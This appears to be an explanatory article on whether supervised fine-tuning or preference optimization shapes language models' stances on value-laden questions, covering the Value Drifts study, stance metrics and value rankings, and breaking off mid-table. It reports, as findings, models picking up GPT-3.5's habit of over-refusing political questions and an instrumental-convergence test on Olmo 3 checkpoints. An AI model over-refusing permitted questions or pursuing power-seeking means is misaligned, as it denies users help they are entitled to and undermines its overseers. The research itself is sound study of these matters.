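# Whether supervised fine-tuning or preference optimization sets a language model's values

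## What are the training stages, and what would it mean for one of them to set a model's values?

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and computes the probability of each possible next token (a word or part of a word). Developers train a chat model in stages. In pretraining, the network learns to predict the next token across a huge body of existing text. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) then trains it to reproduce example answers to prompts, and preference optimization uses comparisons between answers to make the preferred ones more likely. Many developers add reinforcement learning, in which the model generates answers, a program or another model scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. Everything after pretraining is called post-training.

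Users ask chat models about abortion, the death penalty and immigration, and the answers often lean to one side. People have commonly expected human values to enter during preference optimization, the stage that trains a model on judgements of which answers are better. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) write in *Olmo 3* that earlier work treated this stage mainly as a way to align models with human values and preferences. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a text for practitioners, still places it before reinforcement learning because "taste and safety are preference-shaped".

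Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues reached a different result in *Value Drifts* (2025; published in Transactions of the Association for Computational Linguistics in 2026). They found that SFT generally establishes the positions a model takes on value-laden questions, and that preference optimization on commonly used datasets rarely changes them afterwards. When they built pairs of answers that took opposite sides, preference optimization could change the model's positions, by an amount that depended on the algorithm. How far these findings answer the question depends on what "setting" a value means.

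### What the training data look like

The question "Should we stop immigration?", a shortened form of one that Bhatia and colleagues use, can serve as the example for every stage.

The Allen Institute for AI and its university partners documented the training of their Olmo 3 models in unusual detail, releasing the training data and intermediate checkpoints (copies of the model saved during training). Researchers can find out what a stage did by comparing the checkpoints before and after it. The pretraining mix held about 5.9 trillion tokens, 76.1 per cent of them from web pages, which Ettinger and colleagues sorted into 24 topics, including politics. Immigration comes up in newspaper reports, party manifestos and forum arguments, and nobody has marked any of the views in them as correct. The network learns to predict the next token of each document, whoever wrote it. If a researcher then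 asks the pretrained model (the base model) about immigration, it may produce an argument for closing the border, an argument against, or three more survey-style questions. Researchers can still count how often each kind of continuation appears, so a base model has a profile of positions before anyone has tried to shape its views.

The boundary between pretraining and SFT is not sharp. After the main pretraining phase, Ettinger and colleagues trained Olmo 3 on another 100 billion tokens in a phase they call midtraining. They deliberately included instructions with answers and written-out reasoning, so the base model was already trained on the question-and-answer format before SFT.

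An SFT dataset pairs the question with a finished answer. One writer might supply "Countries weigh labour shortages, public services and humanitarian duties differently, and there is no single right policy"; another, "No, closing the border would hurt the economy and divide families." For the purposes of training, either counts as correct. The developer minimises this loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big]$$

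Here $x$ is a prompt, $y$ the example answer, $\mathcal{D}$ the dataset, $\theta$ the network's adjustable weights, and $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ the probability that the network gives to the whole answer after that prompt. Training adjusts $\theta$ to make the logarithm of this probability, averaged over the dataset, as large as possible. Since the network produces an answer token by token, the logarithm is a sum over tokens. Less likely tokens add more to the loss. A token to which the network gave a probability of 0.9 adds about 0.1, and one at 0.01 adds about 4.6. Developers usually count only the tokens of the answer, as *WildTrace* (2026) notes, and treat the prompt as context.

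The loss has no term for opinions and contains no examples of answers to avoid, so a dataset meant to teach clear formatting will also teach a stance on immigration if its answers on the subject share one. Developers know this and sometimes intervene. Many of the reasoning traces in the Olmo 3 SFT data came from the Chinese models QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1, and Ettinger and colleagues filtered out examples whose reasoning reflected Chinese political values.

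For preference optimization, a person or another model compares two answers to the same question. The preferred one becomes the chosen response and the other the rejected response. If the chosen answer defends immigration and the rejected one attacks it, the pair carries a political signal. If both are even-handed and the chosen one is merely better organised, it carries next to none, although the topic is the same. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) dates the first work on learning from preferences to before 2018 and its application to language models to the years from 2019. Bhatia and colleagues test three algorithms:

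- PPO (proximal policy optimization) trains a separate reward model on the comparisons and then trains the chat model to produce answers that score highly, with a KL penalty, a cost that grows as its answer probabilities move away from those of the reference model, usually the SFT model it started from.
- DPO (direct preference optimization) does without the reward model and directly raises the probability of the chosen response relative to the rejected one, measuring both against the reference model.
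- SimPO (simple preference optimization) drops the reference model too and pushes the average log-probability per token of the chosen response above that of the rejected one by a fixed margin.

SFT and preference optimization can use very different amounts of data. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), which follows the Olmo 3 recipe, uses 2.1 million SFT examples and 150,000 preference pairs, so a larger shift in values during SFT could simply reflect the larger amount of data. This is less of a concern for Bhatia and colleagues' experiments, which used either 46,801 or 255,751 examples for SFT and 60,908 pairs for preference optimization.

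The remaining stage is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) describes it as a technique for domains where developers can construct prompts with verifiable answers. Developers can check the answer to a sum or test whether code works, but "Should we stop immigration?" has no verifiable answer. At most, they could require exactly three sentences and have a program count them, which would reward both sides of the argument equally. A common algorithm for this stage, GRPO (group relative policy optimization), samples several answers to one prompt, scores them against each other and makes the better ones more probable, without the extra "critic" network that PPO uses to estimate rewards.

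Ettinger and colleagues also included prompts from non-verifiable domains at this stage when they trained the reasoning version of Olmo 3. Scoring responses to those prompts requires some judgement of quality, and that judgement can favour a stance.

### Expressed values and stances

A model's expressed values are the positions it takes when it answers value-laden questions, which call for a normative judgement and not only facts. An example is "Should we stop immigration?", as opposed to "What is the current immigration rate?"

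Bhatia and colleagues break these positions down into stances. A stance is support, neutral or oppose, as judged for one answer on one topic. The topic in the example is immigration, and the stance concerns the topic, whatever the question proposes. An answer that begins "Yes, we should stop all immigration" therefore counts as oppose. They define a model's value on a topic as the average probability of each stance in its answers. For one stance $s$ and $N$ prompts $x_1, \dots, x_N$ on the topic, that average is

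$$v_s = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{y}\pi_\theta(y \mid x_i)\,q_s(x_i, y)$$

where $y$ runs over the answers the model could give, each weighted by its probability, and $q_s(x_i, y)$ is the probability that such an answer takes stance $s$ on the topic. Worked out for support, neutral and oppose, this gives three numbers that add up to one. A model at 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 on immigration mostly gives answers in favour of it, and value drift is a change in these numbers between two checkpoints.

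Other studies measure values differently. *where do llm values come from*, a post on the forum LessWrong, ranks 265 values by which of two competing values a model's answers favor. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, check whether a model picks the survey answer typical of one demographic group or another. Researchers base all these measures on the model's output.

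None of this establishes what a model believes, or whether it believes anything. Bhatia and colleagues describe values as latent positions behind a model's answers, but they measure the answers. They appeal to the theory of revealed preference, in which economists infer what people want from what they choose. Huang, Durmus and colleagues (2025) are more explicit. In *Values in the Wild*, a study of about 308,000 conversations between users and Anthropic's Claude models, they define a value by what appears to influence a response, "rather than claims about intrinsic model properties".

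Empirical findings also support this caution. Huang and colleagues found that the values in Claude's answers varied with the task, with "healthy boundaries" appearing disproportionately often in relationship advice and "human agency" in discussions of technology ethics. *Probing the Plasticity and Correlation of LLM Value Systems* (Tang, Pan and colleagues, 2026) reports that models' value rankings are not stable and that persuasion can shift them. We would expect a conviction to be more stable. A claim that SFT sets a model's position on immigration is therefore a claim about how the model usually answers a certain kind of question, and the same model may well write a speech for the other side if a user asks for one.

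### Four meanings of "sets"

To say that a stage sets a model's values can mean at least four things, and each calls for different evidence.

**Origin.** A stage sets a position if the position first appears there. Testing this requires checking the base model too, because the position may come from the pretraining text. *Alignment Pretraining* makes a claim about origin in its subtitle, which names discourse about AI as a cause of "self-fulfilling (mis)alignment".

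A stage could be said to set a model's values if it changes them the most, which can be measured by comparing the checkpoints before and after each stage. More than one stage may qualify. For the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 Instruct model, *Where Do LLM Values Come From* reports the most significant changes in both supervised fine-tuning and direct preference optimization, and little change during reinforcement learning.

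A stage can also set a position in the sense that the position it produced remains when training ends. Whether it remains depends heavily on what the later stages contained. A model's stance on immigration will probably survive long training on mathematics problems, but that shows little about how resistant the stance is to change.

Setting a value could mean making it resistant to reversal. Testing this requires training the model towards the opposite position and recording how much training it takes to change. The result depends on the training method. Liu and colleagues gave models a preference for the opinions of one US political party and then tried to remove it. A second round of SFT on roughly balanced data made the models agree equally with both parties, however strong the preference had been, while DPO on balanced data left the preference almost unchanged.

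A hypothetical case shows how much the four can differ. Suppose a developer measures a model's stances on immigration after each training stage, and also tests how many examples of anti-immigration answers it takes to make "oppose" each checkpoint's most common stance.

| Checkpoint after | Support | Neutral | Oppose | Examples needed to reverse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 0.55 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 1,000 |
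| SFT | 0.10 | 0.85 | 0.05 | 1,000 |
| Preference optimization | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.05 | 3,000 |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.05 | 9,000 |

Support for immigration first appears in pretraining. SFT makes the largest change, raising the neutral share by 0.60. Preference optimization makes support the most common stance again, and it remains so through the end of training. Reinforcement learning changes no stance, but reversing the model's stance afterwards takes three times as many examples, perhaps because the model's answers to any one prompt have become more uniform. One could argue that any of the four stages set this model's position. Stance counts alone also can't show whether preference optimization taught support afresh or restored something that pretraining had left in the network and SFT had hidden.

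Bhatia and colleagues base their claim on how far stances move during SFT compared with preference optimization, and on whether the profile that SFT produced is still there afterwards. They explicitly leave it to future work to separate the influence of pretraining from that of post-training, so their result does not show that the positions originate in SFT. They partly test whether preference optimization can reverse SFT's effect, using pairs they built from one supporting and one opposing answer. With those data, DPO shifted stances considerably, while PPO at its standard settings left them mostly where SFT had put them.

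## How can a change in values be measured while a model is being trained?

Bhatia and colleagues' claim about SFT depends on how accurately they measured changes in stance. They asked each checkpoint the same 550 questions, had another model judge the answers, and compared the averages. Value rankings and survey-based scores detect some changes that this method misses, but they miss other changes.

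### From 8,100 prompts to a stance distribution

Bhatia and colleagues call their question set V-PRISM. They started from PRISM, a dataset of 8,100 value-related prompts from annotators in 75 countries. Many of these prompts ask only for facts, and some are statements. The researchers had OpenAI's GPT-4o rephrase each prompt as a natural question. They then turned every question into an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts of similar meaning close together, and used a clustering algorithm to sort the embeddings into 22 groups. They picked 11 groups by hand because the questions in them clearly divide people, which left 3,181 questions. GPT-4o removed any that did not raise a value-based issue with several perspectives. The researchers then randomly drew 50 questions from each group, for a total of 550, to limit the cost of having GPT-4o judge every answer.

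The topics are abortion, climate change action, elections and politics, progressive economic and social policies, work-life balance and labour rights, religion and spirituality, family and relationship values, the death penalty, immigration, racism, and gender equality and LGBTQ+ rights.

Each checkpoint answers each question five times. The sampling temperature, which controls how much the answers vary, is 0.7. Each answer can be at most 256 tokens, or roughly 200 words, which may cut off answers that present both sides before reaching a verdict.

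GPT-4o then receives the question, the answer and the name of the topic, and chooses between support, neutral and oppose. Bhatia and colleagues take the log-probability GPT-4o gave each option and rescale so that the three probabilities add up to one. An answer might receive 0.70 for support, 0.25 for neutral and 0.05 for oppose. Averaging over the five answers to each question and then over the 50 questions gives an estimate of $v_s$, the average probability of stance $s$ on the topic. Each checkpoint is therefore scored on 250 answers per topic, or 2,750 in total.

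If a model's five answers to "Should we stop immigration?" get support probabilities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1, their average is 0.5. Five answers at 0.5 each would have the same average, so the average does not show whether a model is moderate or inconsistent.

The researchers judged training data in much the same way. They searched each dataset for examples whose embeddings were close to those of the V-PRISM questions (a cosine similarity of at least 0.5) and had GPT-4o classify the matches. This gives each dataset a stance profile they can compare with that of a model trained on it.

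To check GPT-4o's reliability as a judge, two of the researchers reviewed 100 answers along with the stance probabilities it had assigned, and they report 92 per cent agreement. Sampling error alone means the true rate could be anywhere from about 85 to 96 per cent. The two researchers also seem to have seen GPT-4o's verdicts while checking, which usually produces more agreement than labelling from scratch.

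A larger check used Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro to label 25,000 answers. Its labels matched GPT-4o's in 93.38 per cent of cases, and the two models' probabilities correlated at 0.89. The mean Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how far apart two probability distributions are and is zero when they are identical, was 0.07. The results are therefore unlikely to depend on the quirks of one judge. But both models sorted answers into the same three stances, so their agreement is little evidence that those are the right categories.

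Drift is the difference between two checkpoints, so some labeling errors largely cancel out. If GPT-4o labels a fixed share of cautious support as neutral, for example, the error affects both checkpoints. The errors don't cancel if training also changes the style of the answers, such as by making them longer and more hedged, and the style affects GPT-4o's labels.

### Drift magnitude and drift time

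Drift magnitude is the change in the average probability of a stance between two checkpoints $t$ and $t'$, which Bhatia and colleagues take to be the start and end of a training phase:

$$M_s(t,t') = v_{s,t'} - v_{s,t}$$

Drift time is the share of the phase that passes before the stance probability comes close to its highest or lowest value:

$$\eta_s(t,t') = \frac{\eta^{\text{ext}}}{\eta^{\text{total}}}$$

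The ratio is the number of steps until the probability first lies within the 95 per cent confidence interval around its extreme value, divided by the number of training steps in the phase.

Take an invented SFT run of 3,000 steps with a checkpoint every 500, and follow the neutral share on immigration:

| Step | 0 | 500 | 1,000 | 1,500 | 2,000 | 2,500 | 3,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 0.30 | 0.52 | 0.66 | 0.70 | 0.69 | 0.67 | 0.68 |

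The drift magnitude is 0.68 − 0.30 = 0.38. The peak is 0.70, at step 1,500. If the peak's confidence interval runs from 0.65 to 0.75, the first checkpoint inside it is at step 1,000, and the drift time is 1,000/3,000, or 0.33. With fewer test questions, the interval might run from 0.50 to 0.90. The checkpoint at step 500 would then fall inside it, and the drift time would drop to 0.17, so noisier measurement would make the same drift look faster.

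Magnitude depends on the last checkpoint, while drift time depends on the peak or trough, wherever it occurs in the run. A stance that rises sharply and then falls back to where it started therefore has a magnitude near zero.

*Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (2026) tests Olmo 3 checkpoints on 76 items for instrumental convergence, the tendency of systems with different goals to pursue the same means, such as acquiring resources. The model showed this behaviour on 25 per cent of items after SFT, 38 per cent after DPO, and 46 per cent at its peak during reinforcement learning. By the final checkpoint the share had fallen to about 12 per cent, 10 items fewer than after SFT. Comparing only the SFT and final models would show this fall but miss the larger rise before it. However, the test is small enough that each item is worth 1.3 percentage points, and the confidence intervals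 for the SFT and DPO checkpoints overlap.

The spacing of the checkpoints also limits how precisely drift time can be measured. For SFT on WildChat, a dataset of real conversations between users and a chatbot, Bhatia and colleagues trained on 255,751 examples in batches of 128 for three epochs, or passes through the data, which takes about 5,994 steps. They saved a checkpoint every 500 steps, so the earliest drift time they could observe is 500/5,994, or about 0.083, and the next is about 0.167.

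They report that the neutral share of the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on immigration took 0.09 of the training phase to shift. That is almost certainly the first checkpoint, at step 500, because 500 steps is about 0.09 of the phase if they counted it as ending at the last regular checkpoint, step 5,500. By step 500 the model had trained on 64,000 examples. The published figure is consistent with the shift taking all 500 steps or only the first 50.

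The experiments with constructed preference pairs have the same limit. Training on 9,453 pairs in batches of 32 for three epochs takes about 886 steps. With a checkpoint every 100 steps, the possible drift times are 0.11, 0.23, 0.34 and so on up to 0.90, plus 1.00 for the end of training. Drift times of 0.45 and 0.56 are one checkpoint apart.

A stance's drift time means very little when the stance hardly moves. In one PPO run, the three stance probabilities on immigration changed by 0.00, 0.01 and −0.01, with reported drift times of 0.34, 0.34 and 0.56. Those drift times only mark when a nearly flat line reached its highest or lowest point.

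### What counts as neutral, and what counts as support

The prompt for GPT-4o defines an answer as neutral if it neither supports nor opposes the topic, "or avoids expressing a stance". Although users would see them as very different answers, both "As an AI, I can't take a position on immigration" and a careful account of the arguments on both sides are neutral under this definition. If training turned a model that always presented both sides into one that always refused, its neutral share would stay the same and its drift magnitude would be zero.

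In at least one training set, the neutral label covers many refusals as well as balanced answers. Bhatia and colleagues checked a random sample of 500 WildChat examples that GPT-4o had labelled neutral and found that 62 per cent were refusals or close to it and 38 per cent were balanced. Much of the increase in neutrality they find after SFT on WildChat may therefore come from models learning to decline, but they report no such split for the models' own answers. A fourth category for refusals would have separated them from balanced answers.

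Some of the drift measured during SFT may also come from the model learning to answer questions rather than from a change in its values. Bhatia and colleagues append the word "Response:" to encourage a base model to answer, but if it continues with more survey questions instead, GPT-4o will presumably label the text neutral. Once SFT has taught the model to answer, measured support or opposition will rise even if the model would have leaned the same way before. Liu and colleagues met a similar problem with multiple-choice questions and decided not to score base models at all. Their base models chose whichever option came first for at least 94.9 per cent of the questions in every set.

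Support and opposition are also hard to measure on some topics, because GPT-4o judges an answer's stance towards a topic label, and some labels, such as "family and relationship values", have no obvious opposite. When Bhatia and colleagues generated answers for training, supporting this value meant favouring diverse and non-traditional families, and opposing it meant favouring traditional ones. The judge's prompt includes the label but not these definitions. An answer praising traditional marriage could reasonably pass as support for family values, and one result suggests that it did. After DPO training in which the "oppose" answers were preferred, the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model's support on this topic rose by 0.21 and its opposition by only 0.05. On the death penalty, where the label is clear, the same training raised opposition by 0.50 and did not change support. Results for immigration,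 abortion and the death penalty are therefore easier to interpret than those for family values or "elections and politics".

### Ranking values against each other

In *Where Does Olmo Get Its Values?*, Sun, Conmy and Engels ranked the values of Olmo 3 Instruct at successive checkpoints, using questions from a dataset of 43,960 queries that Zhang and colleagues published in 2025. Each query lets the model favour one of two values. The original list of about 3,300 values came from conversations with Claude and contains many near-duplicates, so Sun and colleagues grouped them into 265.

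*Brief explorations in LLM value rankings* (Tim Hua and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from the dataset in which a user who says he is helping the police with a cold case asks how to recover deleted files from a suspect's hard drive. The query sets "legal justice" against "experience sharing". Claude 3.5 Sonnet declined to give technical guidance and referred the user to digital forensics experts. The answer scored 2 for legal justice and 0 for experience sharing on a scale from 0 to 6, so legal justice won.

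In the Olmo study, a judge model compares each answer with 14 sample answers. Seven of them range in steps from strongly opposing to strongly favouring one value, and seven do the same for the other value.

Thousands of such contests become a ranking through a Bradley–Terry model, the statistical model that also underlies Elo ratings. Each value $a$ gets a strength $\theta_a$, and the probability that it beats value $b$ depends only on the difference between their strengths:

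$$P(a \text{ beats } b) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta_a - \theta_b)}}$$

The fitting procedure finds the strengths that make the observed wins and losses most probable. Hua and colleagues add a term for queries whose wording favours one side. In their results for GPT-4.1-mini, "dramatic craft" has a strength of 1.71 and "narrative restraint" has one of −0.02. Leaving the wording term aside, the difference of 1.73 gives dramatic craft an 85 per cent chance of winning. For Grok-4, the difference is 7.10 and the chance is above 99.9 per cent.

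Researchers measure drift by fitting a ranking of values at each checkpoint and comparing the rankings. The Olmo study uses the Spearman correlation, which is 1 if two rankings have the same order and −1 if one reverses the other. The method covers far more values than V-PRISM does, but it measures them only relative to each other. If training made a model express every value less strongly by the same amount, the ranking would not change. Researchers also cannot infer a model's stance on immigration from a high rank for "legal justice".

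The Bradley–Terry model assumes that preferences are transitive, so a model that prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. It also assumes that the preference between two values is the same in every context. Language models do not fully meet these assumptions. MINT Research gave models many forced choices between two options and looked for cycles, in which a model prefers an improved version of A to A, A to B, and B to the improved version of A. It concluded that the models' values are still not fully coherent.

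Hua and colleagues tested how well a single ranking describes each model by fitting the ranking on 90 per cent of the contests and predicting the rest. Accuracy ranged from 62.4 per cent for o4-mini to 88.1 per cent for Grok-4, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. A single ranking therefore describes Grok-4 quite well but o4-mini poorly, so a change in o4-mini's ranking between two checkpoints would be hard to interpret.

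A more specific problem is that, for some values, the sample answers that favour the value most strongly are refusals. For example, the scoring guide treats turning the request down as the best way to show respect for intellectual property. The Olmo study gave each value a refusal score, the share of its top-scoring sample answers that refuse, and compared it with the value's rank in each of the 12 frontier models in the original dataset. Values with high refusal scores tended to rank high in the Claude models and low in Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4. A large part of what looks like a profile of 265 values can therefore reflect how readily a model refuses.

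Sun and colleagues found that most of the change in Olmo's values during DPO came from the model becoming less likely to refuse. A change in one habit like this can make dozens of values appear to shift.

The researchers responded by building a second test. They changed the instructions for generating queries so that Claude 3.7 Sonnet would not refuse them, and had new sample answers written without refusals, so every refusal score in the new test is zero. The changes in values still correlated with the original refusal scores, but less strongly. The researchers suspect that a broader factor, something like a general concern for safety, moves many values together even when there is nothing to refuse. If so, measuring 265 values provides far fewer than 265 independent pieces of information.

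### Agreement with one of two groups

Liu and colleagues use multiple-choice questions from OpinionQA, a dataset built on Pew Research Center opinion surveys. They compare two groups of respondents at a time, such as Democrats and Republicans, and keep only the questions on which the groups' most common answers differ. That left 200 questions for party, 156 for education and 104 for religion. They take the option number that the model scores highest as its answer.

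If $n_1$ answers match the majority of group 1 and $n_2$ match the majority of group 2, the agreement score is

$$\text{Agr} = \frac{n_1}{n_1 + n_2}$$

A score of 0.5 means that the model agrees with both groups equally often. Because Liu and colleagues decide what share $p$ of the training examples reflects group 1's opinion, they can also compute how far the model exaggerates the mixture it was trained on. They call this the amplification score:

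$$\text{Amp}(p) = \begin{cases} \text{Agr}(p) - p & \text{if } p > 0.5 \\ p - \text{Agr}(p) & \text{if } p < 0.5 \end{cases}$$

Suppose 70 per cent of the training examples give the Democratic answer. On 100 test questions, the trained model matches the Democratic majority 88 times, the Republican majority 10 times and neither twice. Its agreement score is 88/98, or about 0.90, and its amplification score is about 0.90 − 0.70 = 0.20. A model with a negative amplification score can still have a strong preference. For example, a model trained on 90 per cent Democratic answers that matches the Democratic majority 80 per cent of the time has an amplification score of −0.10.

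The agreement score needs no judge and has a clear zero point. Liu and colleagues also test separately on questions that were paraphrased in the training data and questions that were not, so they can distinguish a learned answer from a wider shift in opinion.

The score leaves out every answer that matches neither group. If one group mostly says "very harmful" and the other "somewhat helpful", a model's answer of "somewhat harmful" is not counted. On questions that training had not covered, an average of between 7.7 and 18.9 per cent of answers were left out, depending on the model, the training method and the pair of groups. Liu and colleagues recalculated the score with all questions in the denominator and reached the same conclusions about amplification. The score also doesn't reflect the size of a majority, so an answer that 51 per cent of a group gave counts as much as one that 90 per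 cent gave.

A model in this test cannot decline or give both sides, which removes the problem of the mixed "neutral" category but also means the test cannot detect neutrality. A model that learned to refuse every political question in conversation could keep the same agreement score, because the researchers only compare the scores of the option numbers.

### Do the answers carry over to other situations?

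Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues objected to tests of this sort in *Political compass or spinning arrow?* (2024) because a model that has to pick an option may take a different position than when it writes freely. V-PRISM avoids forced choice, since the models answer in their own words and only the judge has to choose from a list. The objection applies more strongly to Liu and colleagues' tests. They found that amplification remains when they use the model's probabilities for all options instead of its top answer, but this still limits the model to the survey's options. Their results also vary with the form of the answer. Agreement scores stayed close to the mixture in the training data when the models wrote out their reasoning before choosing, but exaggerated that mixture when the models answered directly.

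Later work suggests that a question's context affects a model's answer more than small changes in wording do. *How Deployment Context Reshapes Model-Level Preferences and Values* reports that a model's choice between two options looks stable when researchers paraphrase the question, reorder the options or vary the temperature, but shifts when the same question comes up inside a realistic use of the model. A consistent answer on a test is therefore weak evidence of what the model will write in a news article or a school essay.

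Hua and colleagues directly compared the value rankings with longer conversations. They used Petri, an open-source tool from Anthropic in which one AI system questions another over many turns, to test 20 pairs of values on the four models whose rankings best predicted held-out contests. When the ranking put one value above another, the conversations showed the same order more often than chance. The match was weaker for GPT-4.1-mini, whose values lay closer together. This supports the rankings where the gap between two values is large, but the test favoured agreement because it used only 20 pairs, chosen because the rankings predicted clear differences between them.

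Predicting what a model will do is even harder than predicting what it will write about a subject. Hua and colleagues wrote 10 requests that a model might or might not refuse, and reworded them to appeal to values that a given model ranked highly. If the rankings captured what drives a model's decisions, models should have refused the reworded requests less often, but in general they did not. The one exception was Grok-4 on a further set of requests that Claude wrote, and Hua and colleagues say this may be noise. They suggest that training may teach models something like fixed rules about refusal, which override other values.

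Liu and colleagues found a similar gap when they ran three standard tests of social bias on their models. The bias scores did not consistently change with the agreement scores. Models with the same agreement score could also differ in how easily a prompt changed their answers, depending on the opinions they had learned in the first stage of training.

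## What does supervised fine-tuning do to the values a model has after pretraining?

Bhatia and colleagues started with four base models, the 3- and 8-billion-parameter versions of Meta's Llama 3 and the 4- and 8-billion-parameter versions of Alibaba's Qwen3. They ran SFT on two copies of each model, one with WildChat and the other with a dataset called Alpaca. Each run went through its dataset three times and could change every weight in the model.

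### Two datasets, two profiles

According to Bhatia and colleagues, the chatbot in WildChat's conversations was OpenAI's GPT-3.5. Users asked it about whatever they liked, including politics. Alpaca is a synthetic dataset. Its makers gave another OpenAI model, text-davinci-003, 175 human-written instructions and answers as examples and had it generate about 52,000 more. These are mostly tasks, meant to teach a model to follow instructions in general.

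On immigration, the two versions of the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3 moved apart. SFT on WildChat raised the neutral share by 0.38, with a drift time of 0.09, and lowered both support (by 0.12) and opposition (by 0.26). SFT on Alpaca changed the neutral share by only 0.01. It raised support by 0.15 and lowered opposition by the same amount. The other three models moved in roughly similar ways:

| Base model | Neutral, WildChat | Neutral, Alpaca | Support, WildChat | Support, Alpaca |
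|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 3B | +0.38 | +0.01 | −0.12 | +0.15 |
| Llama 3 8B | +0.36 | +0.01 | −0.12 | +0.13 |
| Qwen3 4B | +0.36 | +0.05 | −0.22 | +0.01 |
| Qwen3 8B | +0.31 | −0.07 | −0.20 | +0.07 |

Fine-tuning on WildChat raised the neutral share on all 11 topics in all four models, by between 0.10 (Qwen3 8B on racism) and 0.76 (Llama 3 8B on abortion). Alpaca had a much smaller effect. Averaged over the topics, it raised support in Llama 3 3B by 0.08, while WildChat raised that model's neutral share by 0.41. Bhatia and colleagues conclude that SFT strongly initialises a model's values, and most of the evidence that the effect is strong comes from WildChat.

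Dataset size probably isn't the reason, although WildChat is about five and a half times as large as Alpaca. The WildChat models had come close to their highest neutral share on immigration by the first checkpoint, after 64,000 examples. The Alpaca models never moved as far, even though they trained on about 140,000 examples in total, counting repeats.

Bhatia and colleagues asked Llama 3 3B, before and after SFT, whether abortion should be completely legal and free under any circumstances. The base model answered that it should be legal and free in the first three months and illegal after that, except in medical emergencies. After SFT on WildChat, the model first said that as an AI language model it had no personal opinions, then described the arguments on both sides. After SFT on Alpaca, it answered "Yes, I believe that abortion should be completely legal and free" and gave reasons.

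### Habits of the model that wrote the answers

Bhatia and colleagues then looked for these stances in the training data. GPT-4o labelled 72.3 per cent of the WildChat items that resembled V-PRISM questions as neutral, and 67 per cent of the matching Alpaca items as supportive. The first version of their paper gave 62.8 and 61.9 per cent, so the decimals are not very reliable. Models trained on either dataset tended to shift toward its most common stance.

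WildChat's neutrality comes largely from refusals, which made up 62 per cent of the neutral items the researchers sampled. The researchers trace these refusals to GPT-3.5, and in 2023 OpenAI asked its users for help in fixing "over-refusals". Training a model on GPT-3.5's answers makes it more likely to produce the same wording, including the disclaimers.

The wording of the disclaimers may also explain why the change was so fast and so general. GPT-3.5 tended to open such answers with nearly the same words, whether the user had asked about abortion or the death penalty. Training can therefore lower the loss on many examples by teaching one opening. Once a model has written that it has no opinions, a balanced overview is the natural continuation, so the model can become neutral on immigration without learning anything about it.

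A disclaimer does not guarantee a neutral answer. When asked about teaching children about gender identities, Llama 3 8B fine-tuned on WildChat said it had no opinions, then argued that it was important for students to learn about gender diversity. On average, SFT on WildChat lowered Llama 3 3B's opposition to gender equality and LGBTQ+ rights by 0.28 but its support by only 0.02. For progressive economic policies, it lowered opposition by 0.28 and support by 0.38. The models seem to have learned from GPT-3.5 which subjects to treat as open questions, as well as its habit of refusing.

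Bhatia and colleagues suggest, as an explanation for Alpaca's effect, that synthetic datasets tend to contain overly agreeable answers. This fits only part of their results. Support for the death penalty fell slightly in all four models after SFT on Alpaca, by 0.03 to 0.08, while support for gender equality and LGBTQ+ rights rose by 0.08 to 0.23. A general tendency to agree should have raised both, unless the questions on the two topics were worded very differently. A socially liberal lean in text-davinci-003's answers would explain the pattern better, although it would not explain why support for progressive economic policies barely moved.

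The experiment cannot fully separate the effect of who wrote the answers from the effect of the questions. WildChat and Alpaca differ in both, and a chatbot will refuse more often when people argue with it about politics than when they ask for a list of healthy breakfasts. A cleaner test would have GPT-3.5 and text-davinci-003 answer the same prompts. The experiment does show that SFT can change a model's stances a great deal when nobody intended it to. The makers of both datasets wanted models that follow instructions and converse well. A developer who chose WildChat for its realistic conversations would also get a model that avoids taking sides on abortion.

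### What pretraining had already put there

Bhatia and colleagues found that SFT on WildChat lowered Llama 3 3B's probability of supporting abortion by 0.30 and its probability of opposing it by 0.43. Since a probability cannot fall below zero, the base model's probabilities must have been at least 0.30 for support and 0.43 for opposition, which leaves at most 0.27 for neutral. Before SFT, then, the model usually took a side on abortion, and both sides were common.

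Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025), in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, looked for the source of such positions in the training text. They studied Pythia, Falcon 2 and Olmo 3, three model families whose pretraining data do not overlap. Only Olmo 3 also has public data and checkpoints for the stages after pretraining. The researchers drew large random samples of documents, excluding code and mathematics, and had two open-weight language models classify the documents as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral.

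In every dataset, left-leaning documents outnumbered right-leaning ones. The ratio was between 1.66 and 2.55 to one in the pretraining data and 6.28 to one in the SFT data for Olmo 3. The SFT data also contained less political content overall.

The researchers then compared the data with the models on eight policy issues, such as migration, the welfare state and environmental protection. For the data, they counted the documents supporting a policy ($S$) and opposing it ($O$), as judged by GPT-5.4 mini, and computed

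$$\text{stance} = \frac{S - O}{S + O}$$

so 70 supporting and 30 opposing documents give a score of 0.4. For the models, they used 239 statements from websites that help European voters choose a party. One is that childcare should be free for all parents for at least three days a week. They put each statement to a model in 72 versions, combining different wordings with different instructions, and sampled 30 answers to each version. A score near 1 or −1 means that the model reliably took the same side, and a score near 0 means that it went back and forth.

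| Olmo 3 data | Political documents | Left-leaning per right-leaning | Correlation with the model's stances |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 6.0% | 1.77 | 0.92 (base model) |
| Midtraining | 4.9% | 1.66 | 0.91 (base model) |
| SFT | 2.6% | 6.28 | 0.96 (after SFT) |
| DPO | 2.3% | 4.46 | 0.93 (after DPO) |

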